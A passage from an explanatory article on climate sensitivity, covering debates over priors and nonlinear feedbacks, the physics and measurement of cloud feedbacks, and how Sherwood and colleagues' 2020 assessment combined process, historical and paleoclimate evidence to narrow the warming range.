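In 2011, Annan and Hargreaves used priors they considered reasonable and put the upper 95% limit on the warming close to 4°C, and certainly well below 6°C. They suggested that the IPCC could call a warming below 4.5°C "extremely likely", meaning a probability of 95%. The climate scientist Judith Curry was not persuaded, and argued in *Probabilistic(?) estimates of climate sensitivity* (2011) that scientists knew too little to justify any single probability curve, and that climate models shared too many known flaws for the spread of their results to represent real-world odds. She preferred methods that assign upper and lower bounds to a probability and leave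 room for ignorance between them.

Her objection weakens the case for the reassuring limit of 4°C, but it weakens the case for Roe and Baker's long tail just as much, since they also estimated their error from the spread of models. It is also a reason to treat a figure such as 6% as dependent on one set of assumptions. Her objection does not affect the claim that uniform priors on warming had exaggerated the tail, because that claim is about how the answer changes when the prior changes and the data stay the same.

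### Feedbacks that change with warming

Zaliapin and Ghil (2010), in *Another Look at Climate Sensitivity*, argued that treating f as constant fails when f is close to 1, which is the case Roe and Baker's argument depends on. A straight-line relation between warming and energy balance is the first term of a longer series. The next term is normally small enough to ignore, but as f approaches 1, the first term shrinks towards zero and the next term becomes larger.

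Keeping one more term, and using the forcing and the Planck response from the sixth IPCC assessment, the balance for doubled CO2 becomes

3.93 = 3.22 × (1 − f) × T + a × T².

The new number, a, measures how far the response departs from a straight line. If a is positive, the planet sheds heat more efficiently as it warms. If a is zero, the equation reduces to the old formula, which gives infinite warming at f = 1. With any positive a, the warming at f = 1 is finite and equals the square root of 3.93/a. That is about 6°C when a is 0.1 and 2°C when a is 1. Zaliapin and Ghil considered both of these values, as well as 10.

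They also found a fault in how Roe and Baker's supplement estimated the effect of nonlinear feedbacks. Roe and Baker had solved the equation by replacing T² with T times a constant, which makes the equation linear again and only moves the point where the warming becomes infinite.

Roe and Baker replied that one cannot freely choose the value of a. They collected 12 values from published climate model studies, and nearly all lay between −0.06 and 0.06. In their view, a would have to be almost ten times larger to reduce the lopsidedness significantly. Their 2007 paper had said it would have to be about 25 times the effect they had calculated for heat loss and water vapour, and Roe and Armour later said 20 times the largest value in the models. All three figures are for removing the lopsidedness almost completely. Roe and Armour also found that an a of 0.11, less than twice the top of the published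 range, would lower their score from 4 to 2 and eliminate warmings above roughly 8°C.

The equation shows why both sides could feel vindicated. Roe and Baker adjusted the central f so that the central warming stayed near 3.5°C. With the same adjustment and an a of 0.06, an f one standard deviation above the centre gives 4.9°C, compared with 5.5°C from the old formula. An f two standard deviations above gives about 7.5°C instead of 13°C. The main part of the curve hardly moves, while the extreme tail mostly disappears. James Annan, one of the critics on priors, called the point elegant in a blog post, *another look at climate sensitivity* (2010), but noted that a high sensitivity remains possible if the nonlinearity is small.

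Nonlinearity can also make matters worse. Four of the 12 values of a that Roe and Baker collected were negative, meaning that the feedbacks strengthen as the planet warms. If a is −0.06, the equation has no solution when f is just one standard deviation above its central value. Taken literally, this means the planet would not settle at any nearby temperature, although by then the neglected higher terms would matter too. Because the sign of a differs between models, their results are not a reason to dismiss the tail.

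In *Reply to Roe and Baker's comment*, Zaliapin and Ghil (2011) accepted that Roe and Baker had used a straight-line relation deliberately and said that this removed their main concern, but they still doubted that the relation holds over a wide range of temperatures. They added that the long tail requires the error in f to be broad and symmetric. If the error curve leaned strongly towards low values of f, the warming would not have a long upper tail.

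Roe and Armour tested this with lopsided curves for f. A moderately lopsided curve brought their score down to 2, but it took an extremely lopsided one to make the curve for climate sensitivity symmetric. They saw no reason to expect either. They argued that the errors in f should be roughly symmetric, like those in estimates of past forcing, because a weaker forcing and a stronger feedback can explain the same observed warming.

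None of these objections restores the view that the tail would remain however much we learned, and all of them matter less as the margin grows. Roe and Armour thought that further substantial progress would probably require combining several estimates, or comparing models with observations region by region and over time, instead of using only global averages. Measuring the separate feedbacks better is the more direct route. In Soden and Held's set of models, halving the total error from 0.13 to 0.065 would require cutting the error in the cloud feedback from 0.12 to less than 0.05. In Colman's set, even perfect knowledge of clouds would not quite halve the total error.

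## Why have clouds been so hard to pin down?

Warming changes both how much sunlight clouds reflect and how much infrared they trap. These changes often have opposite effects on temperature and partly cancel, and the cloud feedback is their net effect. Because clouds account for most of the error in f, the size of the upper tail depends heavily on how precisely we measure this net effect.

Whether a cloud cools or warms the Earth depends mostly on its height. A low cloud is bright and its top is nearly as warm as the surface, so it reflects a lot of sunlight but sends almost as much infrared to space as the ground would. A thin, high cloud of ice crystals lets most sunlight through and absorbs infrared from below, as the climate physicist Ellie Highwood explains in Carbon Brief's *Clouds study finds that low climate sensitivity is 'extremely unlikely'* (2021). It is very cold, so it sends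 little of that energy on to space. Overall, today's clouds cool the planet.

### Four responses to warming

Low clouds over warm oceans cause the most disagreement. They form in moist air next to the sea, under a layer of warmer, drier air called an inversion, which acts as a lid. As the sea warms, the difference in moisture across the lid grows, so dry air that mixes down evaporates more of the cloud and the dark ocean absorbs more sunlight, which is a positive feedback. But warming also strengthens the inversion over most of the tropics, which holds moisture in and preserves cloud.

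The turbulence that forms and destroys these clouds is often tens of metres across, while a grid cell in a global climate model may be 100 km wide. Modellers therefore have to represent low clouds with simplified formulas, and different formulas give different feedbacks. Chammas, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *High-resolution simulations reveal positive global warming feedback from Pacific low clouds*, simulated the turbulence directly, in boxes 6 km wide with cells about 50 metres across. They chose 500 places in the tropical Pacific and four months of the year, and kept the 7,083 runs in which the clouds stayed low. When they warmed the sea by 4°C, the clouds covered less area but held more water, which offset part of the loss. The median feedback was +0.14 watts per square metre per degree, with a 95% range of 0.02 to 0.25. The mean was twice as large because a few places responded strongly.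 The winds and humidity around each box came from one global model, so its errors carry over into the result.

High clouds add to warming by rising. *Space lidar observations constrain longwave cloud feedback* (2018) explains that they tend to move up until their tops are about as cold as before, so they emit no more infrared to space even though the surface has warmed. Climate models have shown this feedback since the earliest versions, and the physical explanation is plausible, but confirming it by observation takes a long record of cloud heights.

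Tropical storm clouds spread out at the top into wide sheets called anvils, which very probably shrink as the atmosphere warms. A smaller anvil lets more infrared escape but also more sunlight in. Both effects are large, so even a modest error in estimating one can change whether the net effect appears to be warming or cooling.

The fourth response occurs in clouds that contain both ice and supercooled water, which is still liquid below 0°C. Warming turns some of the ice into liquid, and a given mass of water reflects more sunlight as droplets than as ice crystals, so the clouds brighten and the feedback is negative. The more ice the clouds contain at the start, the stronger the feedback. *Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model* (2020) describes how modellers put more ice in their model's clouds, among other changes, to lower its climate sensitivity and match past warming. The icier clouds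 let in so much summer sunlight that it became difficult to keep enough sea ice in the simulated Arctic.

The amount of ice in real clouds is hard to measure. Zhou, Dou and colleagues (2026) write in *Observational constraints from global ice-phase fraction indicate moderate climate sensitivity* that satellite instruments which only receive radiation can misclassify low-lying liquid as ice when clouds overlap. Radar and lidar can measure inside clouds, but they tend to underestimate the liquid because rain weakens the signal.

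### The iris hypothesis

Lindzen, Chou and Hou (2001) proposed in *Does the Earth Have an Adaptive Infrared Iris?* that shrinking high clouds might cancel most of global warming. They compared high cloud with sea surface temperature and found that a given amount of storm cloud came with less cirrus, a thin, icy cloud, over warmer water. According to NASA Earth Observatory, the name "iris" refers to the eye. The iris narrows the pupil in bright light, and Lindzen suggested that cirrus shrinks over warm water, letting more heat escape.

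Lindzen and his co-authors estimated the feedback factor at about −1.1. Adding this to the IPCC's 0.64 for all feedbacks would bring the total to about −0.46, and doubling CO2 would then warm the Earth by only 0.8°C.

Other scientists tested the idea within a year. Hartmann and Michelsen (2002), in *No Evidence for Iris*, traced the correlation to subtropical clouds that have no physical connection with the storms near the equator. When cloud increases over the cooler subtropical water, total high cloud goes up and the average sea temperature beneath the clouds goes down, even if the equatorial storms have not changed. Lindzen's group rejected this criticism. But according to Skeptical Science's *Body of research undermines infrared iris hypothesis*, the iris became a weak positive feedback when Lin and colleagues (2002) used satellite measurements instead of the group's assumptions about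 how much sunlight and infrared the clouds block.

A weaker form of the idea survived in Mauritsen and Stevens (2015), *Missing iris effect as a possible cause of muted hydrological change*, which argued that the lack of an iris effect could explain why climate models were more sensitive than the observed warming seemed to imply. When they added the effect to a climate model, the strongest version lowered the model's climate sensitivity from 2.8 to 2.2°C. The reduction was fairly small because the extra heat escaping and the extra sunlight coming in largely cancelled. RealClimate pointed out that there was little evidence for the change in rainfall that the mechanism requires, although adding the mechanism did improve some aspects of the simulated climate.

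More recent satellite work supports Lindzen's claim that high cloud shrinks with warming, but not his claim about the effect. Wilson Kemsley, Nowack and Ceppi (2026), in *Recent Cloud Controlling Factor Analyses Indicate Higher Climate Sensitivity*, report that models underestimate how much high cloud disappears. The effects on sunlight and infrared are both larger than in the models, but they nearly cancel, so the net feedback from the loss of high cloud is close to zero.

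### Do clouds drive temperature or follow it?

The simplest way to measure the cloud feedback is to check whether clouds trap more energy in warm months than in cool ones. Andrew Dessler of Texas A&M University did this in 2010 with ten years of satellite data. Most of the temperature changes in those years came from El Niño and La Niña, the irregular warming and cooling of the tropical Pacific. Dessler found a cloud feedback of 0.54 watts per square metre per degree with a 95% margin of ±0.74, so it was probably positive but could have been negative.

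Roy Spencer and William Braswell of the University of Alabama in Huntsville objected that such comparisons can confuse cause and effect. Suppose cloud cover does not respond to temperature and varies only by chance. A month with little cloud lets in more sunlight, which warms the sea. Warm months then tend to have less cloud, and an analyst who assumes that temperature drives clouds will report a positive feedback where none exists. In 2011 they added that, in the satellite data, the energy gain tended to come some months before the peak in temperature, as one would expect if clouds were partly driving the changes. They also reported that the climate models they examined did not match this timing.

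Dessler replied the same year with an energy budget. Changes in cloud could have supplied far too little energy to explain the decade's temperature swings, which came mainly from heat moving in and out of the ocean. He also found that models with realistic El Niños came close to the observed timing, even though clouds do not cause the El Niños in those models.

The budget is strong evidence that clouds mostly followed temperature over that decade. Spencer and Braswell's warning about correlations still applies, because even a small influence of clouds on temperature biases the estimate. A more basic limit was that the feedback depends on which parts of the ocean warm, so short records had only weakly constrained its long-run value, as Loeb, Su and Kato (2016) concluded in *Understanding Climate Feedbacks and Sensitivity Using Observations of Earth's Energy Budget*.

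### The models that ran hot

Around 2019, modelling groups began publishing results from a new generation of climate models, some of which warmed much more than their predecessors. Mauritsen and Stevens had given a climate sensitivity range of 2.0 to 4.6°C for the models of 2015. In 2020, Mark Zelinka and colleagues found a range of 1.8 to 5.6°C for the new ones.

Most of the increase came from a stronger cloud feedback outside the tropics. In *Observational constraint on a feedback from supercooled clouds reduces projected warming uncertainty*, Cesana, Ackerman and colleagues (2024) compared the models with satellite data and found that supercooled liquid made up a larger share of clouds in the new models than in the old ones or in reality. Because these clouds have less ice to melt, they brighten less as the planet warms, which weakens this negative feedback.

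Eight years earlier, the same mechanism had been an argument for high climate sensitivity. Ivy Tan and colleagues had found that the models of the time had too little supercooled liquid, and that correcting this in one model could raise its sensitivity to between 5.0 and 5.3°C. Climate Signals' *Observational constraints on mixed-phase clouds imply higher climate sensitivity* summarises the result. Judging by Cesana and colleagues' results, the new models overcorrected. Tan also co-wrote Zhou and colleagues' 2026 paper, which finds too little ice in the new models and a lower sensitivity.

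Several of the hottest models had simulated more warming since the 1970s than thermometers recorded. The IPCC responded by relying less on models in its 2021 assessment. It stopped treating their sensitivities as a separate line of evidence, and it adjusted their projections of future warming to agree with the sensitivity range it had reached by other means. These changes kept the hot models from widening the official range but did not identify which of their cloud feedbacks were wrong.

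### Trade-wind clouds off Barbados

The EUREC4A field campaign tested one mechanism that had produced strong feedbacks in high-sensitivity models. The mechanism involves trade cumulus, the small, scattered clouds that cover much of the subtropical ocean. The hypothesis was that as the climate warms, rising air will carry more moisture up from the layer near the sea, more dry air will come down to replace it, and the clouds will evaporate near their bases.

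Vogel, Albright and colleagues (2022), in *Strong cloud–circulation coupling explains weak trade cumulus feedback*, tested this with a month of flights near Barbados in January and February 2020. One aircraft flew circles 220 km wide about 10 km up and dropped more than 800 instrument packages to measure humidity and vertical motion. A second flew near the cloud base and measured cloud cover.

Mixing had almost no correlation with humidity (−0.08) and a strong positive correlation with cloud cover (0.72). If mixing dried out the clouds, strong mixing would have gone with low humidity and little cloud. The descending dry air did have a drying effect, but broad upward motions that varied from day to day also increased the mixing, and they occurred where the air was moist. The two influences on humidity roughly cancelled.

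Of the ten climate models that Vogel and colleagues checked, only one had the strong link between mixing and cloud, and its clouds responded unrealistically to humidity. The four models with the strongest trade cumulus feedback all exaggerated the effect of humidity, and in each of them the link between mixing and cloud was weak, absent or reversed.

This is good evidence against the strongest trade cumulus feedbacks, and so against one route to a high climate sensitivity. But a month of observations is too short to measure the feedback itself, which involves decades of warming. Vogel and colleagues infer the long-run response from the fact that, in the models, the relations over three hours closely match those over months.

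### Predicting clouds from the weather

Most of the recent satellite estimates use a method called cloud-controlling factor analysis. Researchers first use satellite records to estimate how strongly clouds respond to each of the conditions that govern them, such as sea surface temperature, inversion strength, humidity and vertical motion. They then multiply each response by how much that condition should change per degree of global warming, and add up the results.

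Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a patch of ocean absorbs 2 more watts per square metre for every degree the sea surface warms, because there is less cloud, and 2 fewer for every degree the inversion strengthens. If each degree of global warming warms the sea surface there by 0.8°C and strengthens the inversion by 0.2°C, the feedback for the patch is 2 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.2, or +1.2 watts per square metre per degree.

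Ceppi and Nowack (2021), in *Observational evidence that cloud feedback amplifies global warming*, applied the method to the whole globe, using almost 20 years of monthly data. They related the clouds in each 5° by 5° patch to the weather across a surrounding region spanning 105° of longitude and 55° of latitude. This gave them a huge number of predictors for only about 235 months, and many of the predictors rise and fall together. They therefore used ridge regression, which keeps the estimated responses small unless the data clearly support large ones. The wide region also partly answers Spencer and Braswell's objection, because a cloud can warm or cool the water beneath it but has much less effect on temperatures thousands of kilometres away.

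Ceppi and Nowack tested their method on 52 climate models because they could not check their prediction against the real future. They used about 20 years of simulated weather from each model to predict its cloud feedback under a large increase in CO2, and the predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' actual values. Using the satellite data, they estimated a cloud feedback of 0.43 ± 0.35 watts per square metre per degree at 90% confidence, with less than a 2.5% chance that it is negative. They estimated climate sensitivity at 3.2°C, with a likely range of 2.6 to 4.2°C.

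Dividing their error by the Planck response gives a standard deviation of about 0.07 in f, compared with 0.12 for clouds in Soden and Held's models. If the errors in the other feedbacks are the same as in those models, the total error drops from 0.13 to 0.08.

The estimate still depends on climate models to project changes in temperature and inversion strength. If the models all share a mistake about these, testing the method on the models would not reveal the mistake. The climate scientist Tapio Schneider, who did not take part in the study, told Carbon Brief that it almost certainly ruled out clouds damping global warming, but that cloud feedbacks were "still too uncertain for comfort".

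### Conflicting results in 2026

Wilson Kemsley and colleagues refined the method by analysing low and high clouds separately, with a different set of weather conditions for each. They found a feedback of 0.46 ± 0.16 for low clouds and 0.12 ± 0.24 for high clouds. Their total of 0.64 ± 0.32 has less than a 0.5% chance of being negative. Ceppi and Nowack, who made the 2021 estimate, also worked on this one, so it is more an update than an independent check.

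The three researchers converted this feedback into a climate sensitivity in three ways, and each gave a higher value than before. Two used the relation between cloud feedback and sensitivity across 16 climate models, and gave 4.9 and 4.6°C with a smaller uncertainty. Those 16 models are unusually sensitive, averaging 4.1°C. When the team repeated one of the calculations with 46 models, the estimate fell to 3.7°C. The third used their cloud feedback in the calculation by Sherwood and colleagues, which combines clouds with other evidence, and the central estimate rose by 0.24°C to 3.35°C.

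In that third calculation, a more precise estimate of the cloud feedback made the range of warming slightly wider. The uncertainty in the feedback fell from ±0.54 to ±0.32, but the 90% range for warming went from 2.26–4.70°C to 2.46–4.98°C, an increase in width from 2.44°C to 2.52°C. When Wilson Kemsley and colleagues combined the new central value with the old uncertainty, the range was 2.69°C wide. The smaller uncertainty therefore narrowed the range, but the higher central value widened it by more because it increased the gain.

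Zhou and colleagues got the opposite result. They compared the share of ice in clouds in eight climate models with satellite data and concluded that the models have too little ice and therefore underestimate how much clouds brighten with warming. Correcting this lowered the total cloud feedback from 0.54 ± 0.29 to 0.30 ± 0.37. The likely range for climate sensitivity narrowed from 2.6–4.0°C to 2.5–3.7°C, even though the uncertainty in the cloud feedback grew.

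The table below shows how much these differences matter. Only the cloud feedback varies, while the forcing and all other feedbacks stay at the IPCC's central values.

| Source of the cloud feedback | Cloud feedback (W/m² per °C) | Total f | Warming for doubled CO2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 0.30 | 0.60 | 3.1°C |
| IPCC (2021) | 0.42 | 0.64 | 3.4°C |
| Ceppi and Nowack | 0.43 | 0.64 | 3.4°C |
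| Sherwood and colleagues | 0.45 | 0.65 | 3.5°C |
| Wilson Kemsley and colleagues | 0.64 | 0.71 | 4.2°C |

The uncertainty ranges of the highest and lowest estimates overlap, so the two may not conflict. Each also has a weakness. Zhou and colleagues rely on a relation across only eight models, although it held when they left out each model in turn. Their measurement of the ice share is also rough, at 0.41 ± 0.20. Wilson Kemsley and colleagues depend on models for the future weather, as Ceppi and Nowack did.

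Researchers disagree more sharply about low clouds, including whether their feedback is positive or negative. Cesana and Arouf (2026), in *A reconciled satellite record reveals a negative low cloud feedback*, reconstructed low cloud back to 1979 from satellite and weather data. They found that tropical low cloud had increased by 0.18% per decade, and calculated a low-cloud feedback of −0.79 watts per square metre per degree over 46 years. They write that if this relation continued, it would favour a lower climate sensitivity than recent assessments have given.

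Low cloud has declined globally since 2003, and the extra sunlight absorbed has added to the Earth's energy imbalance. Ceppi, Wilson Kemsley and colleagues estimate in *Emerging low-cloud feedback and adjustment in global satellite observations* (2026) that this absorption has grown by 0.22 watts per square metre per decade, half of the total growth in the imbalance. They attribute 0.09 of that to clouds responding to warming, 0.05 to the direct effect of greenhouse gases on clouds and 0.03 to cleaner air, since pollution particles make clouds brighter. Together these human causes account for about 74% of the trend. The part due to warming implies a low-cloud feedback of +0.39.

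The letter's estimate for natural variation is 0.01 ± 0.08, and its sign depends on which record of inversion strength one uses. Ceppi and colleagues found that current climate models simulate trends similar to the observed loss of cloud, so the loss does not by itself suggest an unexpectedly strong feedback.

### Recent decades and the long run

Cesana and Arouf found a negative feedback and Ceppi and colleagues found a positive one, but both can be right because they measured different things. Cesana and Arouf's figure covers the tropics since 1979 and includes every change in low cloud that accompanied the warming, whatever its cause. Ceppi and colleagues' March letter covers most of the globe since 2003 and uses climate models to separate the response to long-term warming from natural variation.

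The feedback in the made-up patch of ocean can change sign. Suppose that over a few decades, each degree of global warming warms the sea surface there by only 0.2°C but strengthens the inversion by 0.7°C. The clouds respond to each condition as before, but the feedback is now 2 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.7, or −1.0.

Something like this has happened in the eastern tropical Pacific, where the sea has warmed little while air heated over warmer parts of the tropics has spread out above it and strengthened the inversion. *Observational Constraints on the Cloud Feedback Pattern Effect* (2023) uses cloud responses measured by satellite to estimate that the stronger inversion produced a negative low-cloud feedback from 1980 to 2014, although the same clouds should produce a positive one as CO2 rises. Scientists call this dependence on where the warming occurs the pattern effect. The size of the estimate varies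 a great deal with the weather records used, but it is a good reason not to project Cesana and Arouf's −0.79 into the future.

The long-run feedback may not be constant either. Eisenman and Armour (2024), in *The radiative feedback continuum from Snowball Earth to an ice-free hothouse*, warmed and cooled a climate model over a very wide range. The model became more sensitive as it warmed beyond the pre-industrial climate, mainly because of clouds. CO2 also affects low clouds directly, by weakening the cooling at their tops that sustains them. In Chammas and colleagues' simulations, this direct effect added little at twice today's CO2: the combined response to warming and CO2 was 0.15 watts per square metre per degree, against 0.14 for warming alone. At four times today's CO2, the combined response rose to 0.43, so an estimate that is accurate for one doubling could be too low for two.

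Cesana and Arouf report that the climate models that best reproduce the observed amount and trends of low cloud, including its recent increase in the tropics, also have the strongest positive feedback under high CO2 and the highest climate sensitivity. A model can therefore match the negative feedback of recent decades and still project strong warming, and some of the models that assessors discounted may simulate low clouds better than the rest.

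## How did the 2020 assessment narrow the range?

The 2020 assessment narrowed the range mainly by adding estimates of how strongly the whole climate had responded to past changes in its energy balance. Sherwood and colleagues, a team of 25 climate scientists, combined these estimates with studies of the individual feedbacks. The sum of those feedbacks was still about as uncertain as Roe and Baker had assumed in 2007.

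The project grew out of a 2015 workshop at Ringberg Castle in Germany. The evidence on climate sensitivity comes from several disciplines, and few scientists fully understand more than one or two parts of it, so the team brought together specialists in clouds, temperature records and ancient climates. They wanted to know how probable a sensitivity outside 1.5 to 4.5°C was, which evidence counted most strongly against such values, and where further research would help.

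The 2020 assessment defined climate sensitivity slightly differently from usual. Its definition takes the warming that would eventually follow a sudden quadrupling of CO2 if the feedbacks of the first 150 years persisted, and halves it to get a figure for one doubling. In climate models run long enough to compare the two definitions, the equilibrium warming from one doubling is on average only 6% higher, so the difference matters little here.

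### Adding up the feedbacks

Process evidence is an estimate of the total feedback made by adding up feedbacks that were studied separately. Sherwood and colleagues assessed six feedbacks and divided the cloud feedback by cloud type. For each, they weighed satellite data, theory, fine-scale simulations and climate models, then chose a central value and a standard deviation.

The 2020 assessment often set the error wider than the spread among climate models. For clouds over land, the standard deviation among models is 0.03 watts per square metre per degree, but the assessment used 0.08 because the models simulate the climate over land poorly.

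The total came to −1.30 watts per square metre per degree, with a standard deviation of 0.44. With a forcing of 4.0 watts per square metre for doubled CO2, that gives a median warming of 3.1°C and a 66% range of 2.3 to 4.6°C. The range extends further above the median than below it, and the team cited Roe and Baker to explain why.

A sum of feedbacks will be wrong if it leaves out an important one. As a check, the team looked at year-to-year changes in the Earth's energy balance, which reflect every fast feedback, including any that nobody has identified. The most reliable published estimates from such data were close to the sum, at between −1.13 and −1.25, each with an error of about 0.5. But the results depend on the years chosen, which weakens the check. One analysis gave −1.18 for 2001 to 2013 but −0.27 when it included two more years.

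### Warming since the nineteenth century

Whole-system evidence shows how the entire climate responded to a known forcing, which gives an estimate of the total feedback. The most direct example is the warming since the nineteenth century. Between 1861–1880 and 2006–2018, the air near the surface warmed by 1.03°C. Sherwood and colleagues estimated the forcing over that time at 1.83 watts per square metre. At the end of the period, about 0.6 of this was still heating the planet, mostly the ocean. The warming had offset the other 1.2, or about 1.2 watts per square metre for each degree, which implies a sensitivity of a little over 3°C.

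This estimate is very uncertain because of aerosols, the fine particles in polluted air that reflect sunlight and make clouds brighter. They have hidden an unknown part of the warming from greenhouse gases. The team's 90% range for the aerosol effect since 1850 was −0.37 to −3.15 watts per square metre, so the total forcing could have been anything from slightly below zero to 2.7. That range includes zero, the threshold Roe and Armour had described for this method, so the record alone sets no useful upper limit on climate sensitivity.

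The temperature record constrains the low end of the range much more than the high end. The planet has already warmed by about 1°C, from a forcing almost certainly smaller than that of doubled CO2, and the ocean has not finished warming in response. A sensitivity of 1.5°C or less is very hard to reconcile with that.

### The pattern effect

Estimates based on the temperature record must also account for the pattern effect, which is the dependence of feedbacks on where the ocean warms. Warming in the western tropical Pacific restrains further warming because it strengthens the temperature inversion elsewhere, which preserves low cloud, and heats the upper air across the tropics, which then radiates more energy to space. Warming in the eastern Pacific, where air sinks, leads to more warming because the extra heat stays near the surface and low clouds disappear.

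Since the nineteenth century, the eastern Pacific and the Southern Ocean have warmed relatively little. Climate models predict that both will eventually catch up, partly because deep, cold water rising there delays the surface warming. If they do, the feedbacks will amplify warming more than they have so far, and a sensitivity calculated from the temperature record will be too low.

Sherwood and colleagues estimated the size of this pattern effect using experiments with six atmospheric models. When the models ran with observed sea temperatures, their feedbacks implied a sensitivity of 1.6 to 2.1°C. The same models had sensitivities of 2.4 to 4.6°C when CO2 quadrupled. The team concluded that the long-run feedback parameter was higher than the historical one by 0.5 watts per square metre per degree, with a 90% margin of ±0.5.

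Before this correction, the sensitivity most compatible with the temperature record was 2.5°C, which corresponds to a feedback parameter of −1.6. The correction adds 0.5, which gives a parameter of −1.1 and a sensitivity of 3.6°C. The team's full calculation gave 3.8°C. The same correction raises the sensitivity much more when the parameter is closer to zero. For example, changing the parameter from −1.0 to −0.5 would raise the sensitivity from 4°C to 8°C. Because both the aerosols and the pattern effect were uncertain, the temperature record alone was compatible with any value from about 1.9°C to more than 20°C.

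### The ice age and the Pliocene

Past climates provide larger changes to measure. At the coldest point of the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago, the planet was an estimated 5°C colder than before industrialisation, with a standard deviation of 1°C. Air bubbles trapped in Antarctic ice show that the air then contained about 190 parts per million of CO2, compared with 284 in 1850.

The team treated the ice sheets as part of the forcing because their definition of sensitivity excludes changes that take thousands of years. The ice sheets contributed −3.2 watts per square metre, CO2 −2.3, vegetation −1.1, dust −1.0, and methane and nitrous oxide together about −0.85. The total was −8.4, with a standard deviation of 2.

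If the climate is very sensitive, a forcing of this size should have caused a much colder ice age than geologists have reconstructed. The table gives the cooling implied by the team's central estimates. The last column includes their correction for feedbacks that probably amplify less in a cold climate, and a small correction for slow adjustment.

| Climate sensitivity | Ice-age cooling with constant feedbacks | Ice-age cooling with the corrections |
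|---|---|---|
| 2.5°C | 5.3°C | 4.8°C |
| 3.0°C | 6.3°C | 5.5°C |
| 4.5°C | 9.5°C | 7.1°C |
| 6.0°C | 12.6°C | 8.1°C |

Published reconstructions put the ice-age cooling between about 3 and 7°C. A sensitivity above 4.5°C would require cooling at or beyond the top of that range, unless the ice sheets and dust had a much weaker effect than expected, which is possible. If the total forcing was weaker by 2 watts per square metre, a sensitivity of 4.5°C would imply a cooling of only 5.7°C. The team therefore found a sensitivity of 6°C about a third as compatible with the ice-age data as the best-fitting value of 2.5°C, and did not rule it out.

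The other past climate was a warm period in the Pliocene, a little over three million years ago. CO2 was about 375 parts per million, and the planet was roughly 3°C warmer than before industrialisation. This evidence fits a sensitivity of 3.2°C best, but the high end is less certain. Scientists have no air bubbles that old to use, so they infer the CO2 from the chemistry of fossil shells. If the true figure was 350 and the smaller ice sheets contributed almost nothing to the warming, 3°C of warming would imply a sensitivity of about 6.5°C.

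The team also analysed an abrupt warming 56 million years ago, which supported the Pliocene result. They left it out of the final calculation because the continents and the climate were so different from today's that they could not judge how much the feedbacks had changed.

### Combining the evidence

Bayes' theorem combines independent pieces of evidence by multiplying their likelihoods. Suppose one piece shows that the sensitivity is above 3°C, and another that it is between 0 and 4°C. Together they leave only 3 to 4°C. In the same way, a sensitivity that fits the temperature record but not the evidence from the ice age loses most of its probability.

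Sherwood and colleagues started from a prior that treats every value of each feedback as equally probable, and multiplied it by the likelihood of the evidence from the feedbacks, the temperature record and the two past climates. This gave a median of 3.1°C, with a 66% range of 2.6 to 3.9°C and a 90% range of 2.3 to 4.7°C. They then repeated the calculation without some of the evidence or with different assumptions.

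| Calculation | 66% range | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| All the evidence (baseline) | 2.6–3.9°C | 2.3–4.7°C |
| Without the temperature record | 2.3–3.7°C | 2.0–4.6°C |
| Without the Pliocene | 2.5–4.0°C | 2.2–5.1°C |
| Without the ice age | 2.6–4.1°C | 2.3–5.1°C |
| Without either past climate | 2.6–4.6°C | 2.2–6.4°C |
| Without the process evidence | 2.4–4.1°C | 2.0–5.2°C |
| More weight on extreme errors | 2.5–4.0°C | 2.2–4.9°C |
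| Uniform prior on warming | 2.8–4.5°C | 2.4–5.7°C |

The temperature record mainly supports the lower end of the range, while evidence from past climates does the most to limit the upper end. Without either of them, the top of the 90% range rises from 4.7 to 6.4°C. Using a uniform prior on warming also raises the top of the 90% range, by 1°C, because, as Annan and Hargreaves explained, it starts with much more probability close to the threshold. In this assessment, it also assumes, before anyone looks at the data, that a strong feedback of one kind tends to come with weak feedbacks of other kinds. The team saw no reason to believe that, but kept the result from the uniform prior as a test.

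The 2020 assessment took the lowest and highest limits from the tests it treated as plausible, which gave wider, "robust" ranges of 2.3 to 4.5°C at 66% and 2.0 to 5.7°C at 90%. It did not treat removing all process evidence as plausible, because that would discard most of what scientists know about climate physics. Removing that evidence and also using the uniform prior on warming would give a 90% range of 2.3 to 6.9°C.

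The team also described what a sensitivity outside the old range would require. For a value above 4.5°C, three things would all have to be true. The cloud feedback would have to be stronger than satellites and detailed simulations suggest. Either aerosols or the pattern effect must have hidden an unusually large part of the warming so far. And either the ice sheets and dust of the ice age cooled the planet much less than expected, or the feedbacks were much weaker in the cold. The probability of this combination is 7% in the baseline calculation and 18% in the least favourable of the plausible tests. A value below 1.5°C would require similar errors in the other direction, and its probability is negligible.

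In 2021 the IPCC gave a best estimate of 3°C, a likely range of 2.5 to 4.0°C and a very likely range (at least 90% probability) of 2 to 5°C. The likely range was half as wide as the 2013 range. The IPCC drew heavily on the work of Sherwood and colleagues and considered the same kinds of evidence, but it set its ranges by expert judgement rather than by their formal calculation.

### Were Roe and Baker wrong?

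Roe and Baker had expected foreseeable research to make little difference to the range. Their standard deviation of 0.13 in f, multiplied by the Planck response of 3.22, is about 0.42 watts per square metre per degree. The process evidence of 2020 has a standard deviation of 0.44 in the same units, so thirteen years of research on clouds and other feedbacks had not reduced the stated error.

But the two figures measure different things. Roe and Baker's is the spread among a set of climate models, which does not reflect errors that all the models share. The 2020 figure is an expert assessment meant to allow for such errors. Knowledge of the feedbacks may therefore have improved even though the number did not fall, and Sherwood and colleagues called the new evidence on tropical low clouds a significant advance.

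The table extends the comparison to the rest of the evidence. Neither team published these margins. Those in the last three rows come from dividing the forcing of 4.0 by both ends of each 90% range and treating the resulting range as a bell curve in the feedback parameter, whose threshold is zero.

| Evidence | Feedback parameter (W/m² per °C) | Standard deviation | Margin to the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
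| Roe and Baker's example (2007) | −1.13 | 0.42 | 2.7 |
| Process evidence only (2020) | −1.30 | 0.44 | 3.0 |
| Whole-system evidence only (2020) | −1.38 | 0.37 | 3.7 |
| All the evidence (2020) | −1.30 | 0.27 | 4.8 |
| All the evidence, uniform prior on warming | −1.18 | 0.29 | 4.0 |

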